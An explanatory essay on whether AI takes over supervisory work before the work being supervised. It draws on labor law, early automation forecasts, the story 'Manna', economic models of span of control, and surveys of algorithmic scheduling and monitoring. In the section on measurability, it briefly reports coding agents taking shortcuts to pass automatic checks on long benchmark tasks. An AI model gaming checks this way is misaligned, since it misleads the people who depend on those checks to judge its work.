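# Whether AI automates supervisory roles before the work being supervised

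## What supervisors do and why automation was expected to start below them

Supervisors direct other workers and are responsible for what they produce. Most accounts of automation make the bottom-up assumption that machines will take over repetitive jobs first, then skilled ones, and supervisory jobs last, if at all. Artificial intelligence puts this assumption in doubt because a program can draw up a rota or score a phone call while people still do the underlying work. Testing the assumption requires examining a supervisor's tasks separately, since machines may take over some long before others.

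### The tasks in the job

The National Labor Relations Act protects private-sector employees who form or join a union but excludes supervisors, so American labor law has to define who counts as one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Definition of “Supervisor” Under the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA)* (2013) explains that a supervisor is anyone with authority, in the employer's interest, to do at least one of twelve things: hire, transfer, suspend, lay off, recall, promote, discharge, assign, reward or discipline other employees, direct them responsibly, or adjust their grievances. Authority to effectively recommend one of these actions is enough. The work must also require "independent judgment" and be more than routine or clerical.

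The statute mostly concerns power over people's jobs and covers little of the daily watching and checking. Supervision of either people or machines can be divided into six tasks: assigning the work, monitoring it, evaluating it, approving it, hiring or disciplining whoever does it, and answering for the result. The supervised work is whatever the supervisor assigns, checks or approves, whether a person or an AI does it.

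On a Friday evening in a burger restaurant, one shift manager supervises a crew of eight. The manager has written the rota and assigns one person to the grill and two to the registers. During the rush, the manager monitors the queue and the fryers, notices that an order took nine minutes, and evaluates whether the crew was slow or a busload of customers had arrived. The manager must approve the refund of a large order before a cashier can issue it. When a cook turns up late for the third time, the manager has to choose between a warning and a dismissal. On Monday, the manager has to explain the complaints to the regional office. The supervised work is cooking, taking orders, wiping tables and carrying out the trash.

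Answering for the result differs from the other items on the list because a person can direct others without it. The National Labor Relations Board, the agency that applies the act, addressed this in *Oakwood Healthcare*, a 2006 case about charge nurses at a hospital. The Board held that someone directs others "responsibly" only if that person may suffer some adverse consequence when the others do the task badly. None of the charge nurses met that standard, since the hospital did not discipline them or mark them down for other people's failures. The Board still found that twelve of them were supervisors, because they used judgment in assigning staff to patients. Because a program has no job to lose, it too can direct others without answering for the result.

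### Who decides: four levels

A restaurant can be managed by a person, by software, or by some combination of the two. Much confusion about whether AI "does" a task comes from failing to distinguish these arrangements. A four-step scale of automation classifies them by who makes the decisions.

| Level | Who decides | The Friday rota | A refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person alone | The manager writes it from memory | The manager hears the customer out and decides |
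| 1 | A person with software advice | The manager writes it with a sales forecast on the screen | The register shows the customer's earlier refunds; the manager decides |
| 2 | Software with a person's sign-off | A program drafts it; the manager presses "publish" | A program proposes the refund; the manager confirms |
| 3 | Software alone | A program writes it and texts the crew | A program pays any claim below a set limit |

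Supervising one shift can involve several levels at once. The rota may be at level 2 while the manager deals with a late cook at level 0, without any software. The supervised work has to be rated separately. A cook who judges by eye when to turn a burger is at level 0, and a fryer that lifts its own basket when the timer runs out is at level 3 for that step, though someone still has to fill the basket. The scale doesn't show whether a person or a machine does the physical work. A program could make every decision about cleaning a floor and still need a person to mop it.

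### The case for starting at the bottom

*What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a two-page paper from the American research institute RAND, gives an early version of the bottom-up order. Its summary describes automation spreading to repetitive clerical and computational tasks, decisions that are "relatively tangible and quantitative", routine engineering design, and problems that call for discovery and synthesis. The list reads as a progression from simpler to harder work, although the paper describes automation as already under way in all four areas.

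Automation was expected to start below supervisors mainly because a conventional machine needs its steps specified in advance, and routine work is the work whose steps somebody can write down. Factories had spent two centuries making those steps easier to write down. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), the economist Richard Langlois traces this process through pin-making. In Adam Smith's day, ten men dividing the work made about 48,000 pins a day, or nearly 5,000 each. By Karl Marx's time, a single machine made 145,000 a day, and one woman or girl minded four machines. In 1980, one person minded 24 machines and made about six million pins a day. In Langlois's account, dividing the labor had made each step simple enough for a machine, and the remaining worker had become a kind of supervisor.

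The same history also gives a reason to expect that judgment would stay with people. A fast production line works only if its inputs are the ones it was designed for, so people have to deal with unexpected ones before they disrupt the line. Langlois calls these people buffers and includes maintenance workers, engineers and managers among them. Machines can handle variations that were planned for, such as a burger without pickles, but do badly with unplanned events, such as a burst pipe at seven in the evening. IMD, a Swiss business school, makes a similar distinction within the finance department. It says rule-based tasks can be highly and possibly completely automated, while budgeting also requires a tacit understanding of what senior leaders want under uncertainty.

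The remaining reason automation was expected to start below supervisors is trust, as in the earlier example of the nurses. A restaurant owner who leaves someone in charge for the evening wants that person to face consequences if it goes badly, and a cook facing dismissal wants a person to argue with.

These are decent reasons, but they concern tasks, while the bottom-up assumption concerns ranks. Plenty of supervisory work is routine. The Labor Board said in *Oakwood* that an assignment is "routine or clerical" if there is only one obvious choice or if the sole aim is to equalize workloads. That describes a fair share of the work of making a restaurant rota, whereas the floor that the staff clean is different every night. Langlois also quotes the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff, who argued that firms created middle management by moving the easily systematized parts of executive work down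 a level. If Zuboff is right, middle managers do the part of the executive's job that someone had already written down.

### The forecasters who put managers in the path

Some early writers on computers expected automation to reach management. *Automatic Management*, published in the then-new journal *Management Science*, forecast that scientific research would make management "increasingly automatic". In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, wrote that computers were about to reach "the very core of managerial activity", by which they meant judgment and intuition; Myers quotes the passage in *The Impact of Computers on Management*. The column *Will Management Be Automated By 1975* was more guarded, answering yes if automation meant systems planning, new machines or better mathematics, but then raising two harder conditions: that a firm could make all its decisions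 in advance, and that people were not its most important ingredient.

The best-known forecast came from Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, whose 1958 article "Management in the 1980's" made four predictions. Michael (1962), in *Cybernation*, a report for an American think tank, reprinted them:

- Information technology would push the boundary between planning and performance upward. Specialists such as operations researchers would take planning over from many middle managers, and operating rules would govern more of the managers' daily decisions.
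- Large firms would recentralize, with top managers doing more of the innovating and planning.
- The middle would split. Some jobs would lose status and pay because they needed less skill and autonomy, and others would move up into the top group.
- The line between top and middle would harden until it resembled the one between hourly workers and their first supervisors.

Leavitt and Whisler supported the first prediction by comparing it to an earlier change in industry, which had taken planning away from hourly workers and given it to industrial engineers. The workers went on performing the job. In this pattern, people lose the planning part of a job before they lose the rest of it. Leavitt and Whisler expected the same to happen one rank higher, but not at the top. The planning was to go to human specialists using computers, so on the four-step scale this is mostly a move from level 0 to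 levels 1 and 2.

Donald Michael, a social scientist, went further and expected growing numbers of middle managers to lose their jobs. He thought displaced factory and service workers might train "up" or "over" into something comparable, but middle managers had few places to go. Other firms would also have to computerize to compete, government was already doing so, and there was room for only a few at the top. Michael expected job losses among both managers and the workers below them, and he did not say managers would go first. His report's chapter on jobs opens with the factory floor, where chemical companies had cut production jobs by 3% since 1956 while output rose 27%. It then turns to the Census Bureau, which in 1960 needed fifty statisticians for tabulations that had taken 4,100 in 1950.

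Leavitt and Whisler did rather well on timing, but their record on the cause is poor. Nearly all of the thousand largest American companies claimed to have downsized after the early 1980s, according to *Middle Management Downsizing*, and many observers held information technology responsible. But the same article notes that earlier research had found information technology *increasing* middle management, and that thirty years of studies had produced inconsistent findings. A firm that removes a layer of managers may also give their tasks to the managers who remain, without automating any supervisory task further. Myers objected that Leavitt and Whisler had extended the rapid progress of the 1950s to the 1980s.

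### Simon on hands and grievances

In his 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", which Langlois quotes at length, Simon predicted that in much less than twenty-five years machines would be technically capable of replacing people in "any and all human functions in organizations". But he argued that who did what would depend on comparative advantage, not on technical capability alone. Comparative advantage is the economic principle that work should go to whoever is *relatively* better at it.

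Suppose a computer does an executive's work equally well, but makes investment decisions a hundred times as fast and handles employee grievances ten times as fast. An hour of computer time saves a hundred executive hours if spent on investments and only ten if spent on grievances, so the firm gives the computer the investments and leaves the executive with the grievances. On this reasoning, automation takes over the analytical part of a manager's job first, however senior the manager. The argument depends on computing time being scarce. Once an hour of it costs less than ten hours of an executive's pay, the firm has reason to buy more and automate the grievances as well.

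Simon also thought physical work would take longer to automate than thinking. "We are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs," Simon wrote in the essay. The obstacle was that physical surroundings vary, and Simon saw two ways to deal with it. A designer can build a machine that adapts, as a walker adapts to rough ground, or can make the surroundings more uniform, as railroads did by laying track. The second is usually cheaper where the volume is high enough to pay for it. A burger chain can standardize its patties and put them on a conveyor, but the messes young children leave in its booths will still vary.

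Simon predicted that machines would match the brain's problem-solving within about a decade, but they had not done so by the end of the 1970s. His ranking, which put the automation of thinking before that of perception and movement, held up better. More than forty years after Simon, Langlois judged that engineers were still far from duplicating human perception and movement. General-purpose AI models have since made Simon's claim about thinking look more like a prediction made decades early than a mistake. They cast more doubt on Langlois's expectation that economics would keep favoring narrow machines and leave judgment to people.

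Simon expected that redesigned production would need less direct supervision of workers, and that the remaining bosses would plan for and deal with whatever was not routine.

### "Manna"

In Marshall Brain's story *Manna* (2003), a computer program directs fast-food workers without anyone standing over them. The story is set at Burger-G, a fictional chain whose restaurants each employ about fifty people under a manager and a couple of assistants. The chain installs the program, also called Manna, on an ordinary PC in the back of one restaurant. Manna reads the cash registers and the time clock, receives signals from "help" buttons that customers press, and gives each employee instructions through a headset, one small step at a time. An employee cleaning the restroom hears an instruction to put out the warning cone, says "OK", and hears the next. Afterwards Manna sends a colleague to inspect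 the sink and the mirrors.

In Brain's story, the chain then cuts more than 3,000 of its better-paid store employees, mostly managers and assistant managers, but keeps the burger flippers. This saves nearly $100 million a year. Later versions of the software take over the remaining supervisory tasks. Version 2.0 phones in replacements for absent staff. Version 3.0 dismisses people, with a security guard there to hold the papers. Version 4.0 times workers and compares them with an industry average, such as four minutes ten seconds for a task that takes three minutes thirty on average. By that point assigning, monitoring, evaluating and disciplining are all at level 3, while people still do the cleaning and most of the cooking.

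Brain's story is not evidence, because he chose the outcome, the near doubling of worker performance that makes it profitable, and software that never writes a bad rota. It is useful as a thought experiment because it changes so little. Machines in the story cannot yet see well enough to clean a restroom, but the information a shift manager uses already passes through the registers and the clock, or can be entered by pressing a button. Under those conditions, automating the manager costs less than automating the workers. The arrangement is also unstable, and the narrator marks the year when computer vision "came of age" as the next turning point.

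Live Science's *It Has Come to This* called a real product, Hyperactive Bob, "frighteningly close to Manna". Bob, made by Hyperactive Technologies, used a camera to count the cars in a restaurant's parking lot, combined the count with live sales data and the restaurant's own history, and showed staff on a touch screen how much of each food to cook. Employees pressed the screen when the food was ready. The article reported that Zaxby's, a chicken chain with 330 restaurants, was licensing it. Bob resembled Manna only in part, because it set cooking quantities and the article describes no rota-writing, scoring or firing. The manufacturer claimed that Bob was more accurate than most seasoned employees and paid for itself within a year.

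## How to tell which is automated first, and what decides it

Hyperactive Bob set how much food a restaurant cooked, while people did the cooking. Whether that counts as automating the supervisor first depends on what "first" means, and people who argue about the bottom-up assumption often mean different things by the word.

### Three meanings of "first"

"Automated" can refer to tasks, authority or jobs. Supervision is automated before the work being supervised if AI does a larger share of the supervisor's tasks than of that work, if software decides without a person's sign-off more often in supervision than in that work, or if supervisors become redundant sooner than the people they supervise.

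Suppose the owner of the burger restaurant installs software that drafts the rota, times every order and scores each shift, and the manager confirms each decision. Supervision is now well ahead of cooking by number of tasks automated, but it is behind at least one part of the kitchen by how much authority the machine has, because the manager approves everything the software proposes (level 2) while the fryer lifts its basket by itself (level 3). No manager has lost a job, since somebody still has to run the restaurant on a Friday night. A year later the owner, who has a second restaurant with the same software, puts one manager in charge of both and dismisses the other, which halves the number of managers without changing the level of any task.

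AI can also shrink a supervisor's work without doing any of it. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and employment, reports that AI adoption in software development shifted time from project management and coordination to technical work. A developer who gets an answer from an AI assistant has one less thing to arrange with colleagues, even though no program does the arranging. Employment figures alone therefore can't show which tasks AI has taken over.

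### The paired test

A reader can test the claims about tasks and authority by rating a supervisory task and the work it supervises from 0 to 3 on the scale of who decides. If the supervisory task scores higher, automation has reached supervision first for that pair. Each pair needs its own comparison, because averaging the scores for tasks as different as rota-writing and dismissals would hide how far each is automated.

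When an AI agent writes a piece of software alone and a person then approves it, the writing is at level 3, and the person's involvement counts only in the rating for approval. Rating the writing at level 2 would count the approval twice. The ratings should also reflect what people do, even if the procedure says something different, so if a manager presses "publish" without reading the rota, the decision should be rated as the program's.

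In a warehouse where pickers carry handheld scanners, software sends the next item and its shelf to the scanner, logs the time of each scan and compares the picker's rate with a target. A human supervisor sees the slow rates and decides what to do about them. The picker still has to reach into the bin, tell the right box from the one next to it and notice if a corner is crushed.

In software development, by contrast, Anthropic's AI model Claude writes roughly 90% of the code on the team that develops Claude Code, the company's coding agent, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) lists the layers of review for that code as automated checks, AI reviewers, and human approval that depends on the risk. The ratings below are rough, and the warehouse is hypothetical.

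| | Warehouse picking | Coding with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| The supervised work | 0: the picker decides how to find and handle the item | 3: an agent writes and tests a change |
| Assigning | 3: software sends the next item | 0 or 1: a developer decides what to build |
| Evaluating | 3: each scan updates the picker's rate | 2: AI reviewers list faults and a person can overrule them |
| Approving | 3: a matching barcode closes the pick | 1 to 3, depending on the risk |
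| Disciplining | 1: a supervisor reads the rate and decides | No close equivalent |
| Answering for the result | 0 | 0 |

In the warehouse, supervision is more automated than the work being supervised on most rows of the table, contrary to the bottom-up assumption that the supervised work is automated first. That assumption mostly holds for Anthropic's coding team. The team is probably further along in automation than most because Anthropic sells the agent the team uses, but the direction is the same elsewhere.

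The warehouse result depends partly on where one draws the line between supervision and picking. Before scanners, pickers worked from a paper list and chose their own route. If planning the route counts as part of picking, then software has automated some of the picking too, and the gap is smaller than it appears in the table. Leavitt and Whisler described the same change on the factory floor, where workers lost the job of planning their work but still did the labor.

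### What moves the order

Economists used to sort tasks mainly by whether they were routine. AI models learn unwritten rules from examples, so, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, whether a task is routine no longer determines whether a machine can do it. Five other conditions better explain why the warehouse and the coding team differed in whether supervision or the work itself was automated first.

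The order also depends partly on whether the work is physical. An improvement in an AI model reaches every computer that runs it within days, but a robot has to suit the building it works in, and older robots stay in service beside newer ones. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) uses this difference to separate AI from machines that do manual work, and treats robots that could handle caregiving or construction as a future prospect. When the work is physical, the supervisor's job therefore tends to be more exposed to automation than the worker's, as in the warehouse. The worker's job tends to be more exposed where the surroundings have already been made uniform. The pin factory, for example, automated pin-making long before it automated the job of minding the machines.

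**Whether checking is faster than doing.** *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) explains that code review once kept pace with coding because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. An agent now produces a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, the amount of code in each change submitted by a person grew by 106% in a year, and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. Together, these increases amount to about three times as much code per developer, and the share of changes that reviewers reach within 24 hours is falling.

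The delay shows up in what companies ship. Using data on more than 100,000 developers, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimate in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that successive generations of AI coding tools raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. They attribute the delay to human bottlenecks later in the process. Here AI has clearly reached the supervised work first.

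Automated checking also costs money. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that having an agent verify its own work at every step raised the total cost to between 3.0 and 3.9 times that of a run without verification. Even with a small, cheap verifier, the total was more than double. In a warehouse, by contrast, checking a barcode costs almost nothing because it only requires comparing two numbers, while a person has to fetch the box by hand.

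Which is automated first depends partly on whether machines or people can easily check the work. A firm can automate the checking when a machine can do it easily, and it can safely automate the work when a person can easily check the result. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) says chatbots and image generators found customers early because people could easily check their output. Anyone can look at a picture and see whether it is good enough. The difficult cases are those where checking is hard for everyone, as with scientific papers. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that a paper's plausible surface reveals little about whether its argument holds, so each reader has to reconstruct the argument.

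Expensive checking doesn't guarantee that a human checker stays. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI and not check. In their illustrative numbers the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 to the worker, failure costs 6, and using the AI is free. Suppose doing the task by hand costs 2.5 in effort. The worker's options then come out as follows:

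- By hand: 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0.
- By AI, unchecked: 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1.
- By AI, checked by someone who is good at spotting its errors: about 4.0, with the success rate up to 80%.

A worker who is bad at spotting errors gains too little from checking, so skips it and takes the 3.1, and the success rate drops from 75% to 65%. This is a sensible choice for the worker, but it leaves the employer worse off. In the model, a small change in the worker's skill or the AI's quality can also shift the worker abruptly from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes a similar prediction about whole firms, which come under pressure to use unverified work as automation gets cheaper and expert checking gets more expensive.

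**Whether results are measurable.** The warehouse software can evaluate pickers because it already has their items per hour. But a good measure also helps automate the supervised work, since an agent can keep trying until it passes. Meta used AI to write software tests, and a program kept only those that ran, passed reliably and covered new code. Engineers then accepted 73% of the recommended tests, according to *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a synthesis of research on coding agents. The work and the first round of evaluation were automated, but people still gave the approval.

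Longer coding tasks are harder to measure. In a benchmark of very long tasks that Bhati cites, agents took shortcuts to get through the automatic check in 13.8% of attempts. The tests can also be wrong. OpenAI audited 138 problems from a widely used coding benchmark that one of its models had not solved consistently, and found material faults in the tests or problem descriptions for 59.4%. A firm that relied on such tests to automate its evaluators would sometimes reject good work and pass bad work.

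Which is automated first depends partly on how much harm an error does and whether it can be undone. A hospital can let software draft a ward's rota, which is a supervisor's task, well before it lets a machine give patients their drugs, because nurses can swap a bad shift but nobody can take back a wrong dose. In software development, the supervisory step is the riskier one. A draft does no harm until somebody approves it, so the firm can let AI write as much as it likes and concentrate people on the approval. Bhati suggests that a high-risk change may need independent tests, security checks, a review by whoever owns that part of the code and a trial release to a few users, while an edit to the documentation needs far less. According to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, the team tries to find the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or the number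 of changes it has to undo.

**Who must answer for the result.** Responsibility can protect either the supervisory task or the supervised work from automation. The same team works by the rule "You land it, you own it", where landing a change means merging it into the shared code. The rule keeps a person approving changes however good AI reviewers become, and largely regardless of who or what wrote the code. In trucking, the driver holds a license and answers for the driving, and a haulage firm can leave that arrangement in place while it hands the dispatcher's job of assigning loads to software.

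These conditions often conflict. Code is digital and partly measurable, which should make reviewing it easy to automate. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote, but 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

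### How many workers one manager can serve

The number of managers a firm needs can change even if AI does none of a manager's tasks. The standard explanation comes from economist Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), in which workers learn to solve common, easy problems and pass the rest up to specialized problem-solvers. This reduces the total expertise needed, because only a few people have to learn to solve the rare, difficult problems.

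In the simplest version, each worker meets one problem per period and solves a share z of them. The remaining share, 1 − z, goes to a manager, who spends h of a period on each problem. A team of n workers therefore takes up n × h × (1 − z) of the manager's time. The manager has one period to give, so the largest team is

n = 1 / (h(1 − z)).

Suppose a manager takes half a period (h = 0.5) to handle a problem, and workers solve 80% of the problems they meet. One manager can then serve 1 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 10 workers. If an AI assistant raises the workers' share to 90%, one manager can serve 1 / (0.5 × 0.1) = 20. A firm with 200 workers now needs 10 managers instead of 20, although AI did none of the managers' work and every supervisory task is still at level 0.

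The firm would get the same result by giving the AI to the managers. If it halved the time they spend on each problem, from 0.5 to 0.25, the span of control would again go from 10 to 20. The organization chart would look the same in both cases, although AI helped with supervision only in the second. *The Headless Firm* (2026) cites research that found an effect of this kind, in which algorithmic management took over routine supervision and managers could oversee larger teams.

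The span can also shrink. Suppose AI agents let each worker handle three times as many problems and send 10% of them up to the manager instead of 20%. Each worker now sends up 0.3 problems per period instead of 0.2, so one manager can serve only about 7 workers. The effect on jobs depends on demand. If customers want no more than before, the firm needs about 67 workers instead of 200 and 10 managers instead of 20, so it cuts a larger share of its workers than of its managers. If customers want three times as much, it keeps all 200 workers and needs 30 managers.

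*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) extends Garicano's model by adding AI errors and the time people spend finding and correcting them. It covers four cases, in which AI either does or assists the work of either the workers or the experts above them. In all four, the span of control first narrows and then widens as the AI improves. When AI takes over workers' tasks, early improvements reduce the need for workers but leave the need for experts about the same. Later, the remaining, better-qualified workers pass up so few problems that the experts can take on larger teams. On this account, a firm that cuts its managers at the start loses them when it most needs people to catch the AI's errors.

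### AI as worker or as problem-solver

Garicano's model leaves open where AI would fit in the hierarchy. In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI can either do the work or help those who do it. A person's knowledge is the share of problems they can solve alone, from 0 to 1. People who know less become workers, and people who know more become "solvers", who help with the problems workers can't handle. If knowledge is spread evenly across the population and h is 0.5, the least knowledgeable 76% of people become workers and the other 24% become solvers.

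AI then arrives as a large supply of identical agents. If their knowledge is at a worker's level, such as 0.425, firms are bound to use AI as a worker. Routine labor becomes cheap, demand for solvers rises, and the most knowledgeable human workers become solvers. If their knowledge is 0.85, which is above the old dividing line, firms are bound to use AI as a solver. People who know little take their questions to it, and the least knowledgeable human solvers move down into routine work. Firms in this example also use AI as a worker under the best human experts, each of whom can serve 1 / (0.5 × 0.15), or about 13, AI agents.

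An AI that can do everything a person of equal knowledge can do, and that improves steadily, would therefore take over roles in roughly the order the bottom-up assumption predicts. The result changes if the AI can only give advice, whether for technical reasons or because a regulator forbids more. Such an AI can't be a worker, only a solver, and it becomes worth using much earlier. In the same example, it becomes worth using at a knowledge level of about 0.36, less than half the level at which an unrestricted AI must become a solver.

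Customer service has examples of AI doing part of a supervisor's job and of AI doing the supervised work. One company gave its support staff an AI assistant that suggested answers during conversations, and the least skilled staff gained most, as they would from a helpful supervisor. The payments company Klarna used OpenAI's models to automate more than 700 customer service roles.

This result may only partly answer the question about supervisors, because it is about expertise, which is only part of what most supervisors bring. A solver in the model only answers hard questions. It doesn't assign work, watch anyone, approve a refund or dismiss a cook.

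The result also depends on several assumptions. There is more computing power than people to pair it with, so AI never has to be saved for its best use. There is also more work available than people and machines can do, which rules out unemployment. Ide and Talamàs show that without this second assumption, everyone who can solve fewer problems than the AI loses their work, and the most knowledgeable people stay on to handle what it can't solve. Firms have two layers at most and all use the same AI. AI never fills both layers of one firm, because an AI solver could solve only the problems that the AI worker below it can already solve.

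That last feature fits badly with the 47% of survey respondents whose organizations have AI agents review their own code. In the model, an agent never makes a mistake on a problem it knows how to solve. Real AI systems sometimes do, so a second pass can be worthwhile even when the same system does it. The model also ranks everyone on a single scale of knowledge. *The Turing Valley* (2024) gives knowledge two dimensions, so a person and an AI can each know things the other doesn't. Neither is then the natural superior, and together they may solve problems that neither could solve alone.

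Other models reach different conclusions because they start from different facts about managers. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) starts from pay. It assumes that the price of AI rises with capability no faster than wages rise with skill, and derives conditions under which middle managers are especially exposed to automation. If a manager earns twice what a worker does and the AI for each job costs about the same, the firm saves more by replacing the manager. Banerjee and Singh call the pricing assumption a premise of the model and say that other assumptions would give other results. They also adjust costs for risk, which could cancel the saving where a manager's mistakes are expensive.

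Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, start from coordination, the ability to make a group work well together. In their example, coders and writers score 9 on their own skill and 1 on the other's, while coordinators score 1 on both. A coordinator would be the weakest worker in the economy alone, earning 0.70, but earns 2.41 when added to a team of six specialists because they make everyone else more productive. Imas, Koh and Legg judge current AI to be fairly poor at coordination, and cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because they lost information in handoffs, worked at cross purposes or checked badly. They link that weakness to steady or rising demand for experienced managers, even as AI matches or beats people at a growing share of the work those managers direct.

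## Scheduling, monitoring and judging human workers

Many employers use software to do parts of two supervisory jobs, writing rotas and timing work, and a program can do both without being good at coordinating people. Researchers call this algorithmic management, meaning software that fully or partly does tasks human managers used to do. It is older than the current wave of AI. Desmarais's *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* cites a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute who dates it to the 1990s. Much of it is ordinary software that counts, sorts and compares.

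### From a forecast to a warning

Scheduling starts with a forecast of demand. In a hypothetical warehouse, a program uses sales from earlier Tuesdays to predict orders for this Tuesday between noon and four. It predicts 160 orders in the first hour, 240 in each of the next two and 200 in the last. The firm expects one picker to complete 40 orders an hour, so the staffing requirement is 4, 6, 6 and 5 pickers, or 21 hours of work.

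The program then has to turn these requirements into shifts with names on them. *Store Labour Scheduling*, a worked example for shops, treats this as integer programming, a method for finding the cheapest combination of whole units that meets a list of conditions. If a shift of type s costs c(s) and x(s) people work it, the program looks for the numbers that minimize

total cost = sum of c(s) × x(s)

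while keeping enough people present in every hour. Each worker's availability, caps on weekly hours and local scheduling laws add further conditions.

In the warehouse, if everyone has to work all four hours, the program must roster six people for 24 paid hours. If it can also use three-hour shifts, it rosters four people for all four hours and two from one o'clock to four, for a total of 22 paid hours. At $20 an hour, the firm saves $40, and two workers each lose an hour's pay.

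A rota can cover every hour at the lowest cost and still be miserable to work. The American Association for Physician Leadership describes a large study of retail shifts that measured schedules by how much notice employees got, how much control they had, how tiring the sequence of shifts was, and whether colleagues in the same store were treated better. The cheapest rota will do well on these measures only if the firm sets them as conditions or someone corrects the rota by hand. Workday, which sells scheduling software, says its product assigns people by availability, preferences and skills. It says the product saved store managers at one customer, Mister Spex, 30 to 40 minutes a week on scheduling, which is useful but only a small part of a manager's job.

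Once the shift begins, software sends each picker the next order and logs every scan. Amazon is testing a tool called Full Facility Load Balancing that rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags people to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026).

The program turns the scans into a score. If the target is 40 orders an hour, a picker who completes 36 scores 90%. The firm sets a threshold, say 95%, below which the program drafts a warning, and perhaps a higher one that earns a bonus. The score can also affect the next rota. Legion's *The Role of AI in Transforming Scheduling in Workforce Management* advertises software that uses productivity scores to schedule top performers at peak times. FBA.help's *Amazon workers are supervised by AI* reposts an older report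 by The Verge, which described an Amazon system that tracked "time off task" and could warn and even dismiss workers without a supervisor's involvement, though a supervisor could override it.

A manager can step in at almost any point if the firm allows it. In Workday's forecasting tool, a person can multiply the forecast to account for a season or an event before turning it into a staffing plan. If the warehouse manager expects a promotion to raise orders by a quarter, the forecast rises from 240 to 300 and the staffing requirement rises to 7.5, which rounds up to eight people. The manager might also swap two names on the rota, send a picker to another aisle, excuse the minutes lost to a jammed conveyor or cancel a warning.

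It matters which of these steps the manager can change. Suppose Tuesday's orders include a lot of heavy boxes, and each picker can complete only 36 an hour. Six pickers complete 216 orders an hour, fall 24 further behind every hour, and each score 90%, which triggers a warning. If the manager brings in a seventh picker, the team keeps up, but 240 orders shared among seven people is about 34 each, so the scores drop to 86% and the manager has seven warnings to cancel. The mistake is in the expected rate of 40 an hour, which somebody entered months ago, and perhaps nobody on the shift has permission to change it.

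### How much of this firms use

The widest employer survey of these tools is *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. One mid-level manager at each of over 6,000 firms in six countries said whether the firm provided any of 15 kinds of tool: four for instructing workers, seven for monitoring them and four for evaluating them.

| Share of firms with at least one tool | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | Japan |
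|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instructing | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluating | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

More than three quarters of the American managers said their firms provided at least ten of the 15 tools. Firms in the other countries were far more willing to use software to assign and monitor work than to evaluate workers. Across all six countries, 23% of firms used a tool to reward good performance and 14% used one to sanction poor performance. This is roughly what one would expect if automation is limited by the harm errors cause and the need for someone to answer for them. The OECD suggests regulation and workers' attitudes among the possible reasons.

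These figures don't measure how much software has replaced managers' judgment. The OECD's definition includes software that collects data about workers without processing it, so a firm can count toward the 90% by using a digital time clock. The tools need not involve AI, and the OECD's summary doesn't separate AI from simpler programs. Nor does it separate tools that advise managers from those that make decisions without a manager. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) found that most current applications assist human managers rather than fully automating their decisions. Most of this software is therefore at level 1 or 2 on the scale of who decides.

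Other surveys give very different totals. In the European Parliamentary Research Service's comparison, the share ranges from 14.5% of firms in one EU survey to 51.3% in another, while a third survey found that 42.3% of workers were affected. The surveys cover different groups and ask different questions, and narrow questions produce much lower figures. In a 2025 survey of the North American hourly workforce, cited in Teambridge's *Shift Scheduling in 2026*, fewer than 11% of managers used software that generates schedules automatically, and 40% still texted or called people to fill shifts. Many firms own a tool that does some supervisory task, but far fewer let one write the schedule. Legion, which ran the 2025 survey, sells scheduling software and has some interest in showing that most of the market is still unserved, but the gap between 11% and 90% is too big for that interest to explain.

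The OECD's respondents were also managers, so the survey reflects only their view of these tools. Six in ten said the software improved their decisions. Nearly two thirds reported at least one concern, most often that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision (28%) or that they couldn't follow the tool's logic (27%). TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, objects in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that the 63% of firms that say they consult workers about the tools mainly consult managers.

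### Managers who overrule the rota

Software recommendations have little effect when managers override them, and many do. Business Insider reported in 2026, based on Amazon's internal documents and messages, that warehouse managers kept overriding the company's staffing software. According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, the managers complained that the software pulled people out of areas that urgently needed them and didn't account for individual employees' strengths and weaknesses. Some found loopholes that let them add staff hours, and some asked their superiors to switch the controls off.

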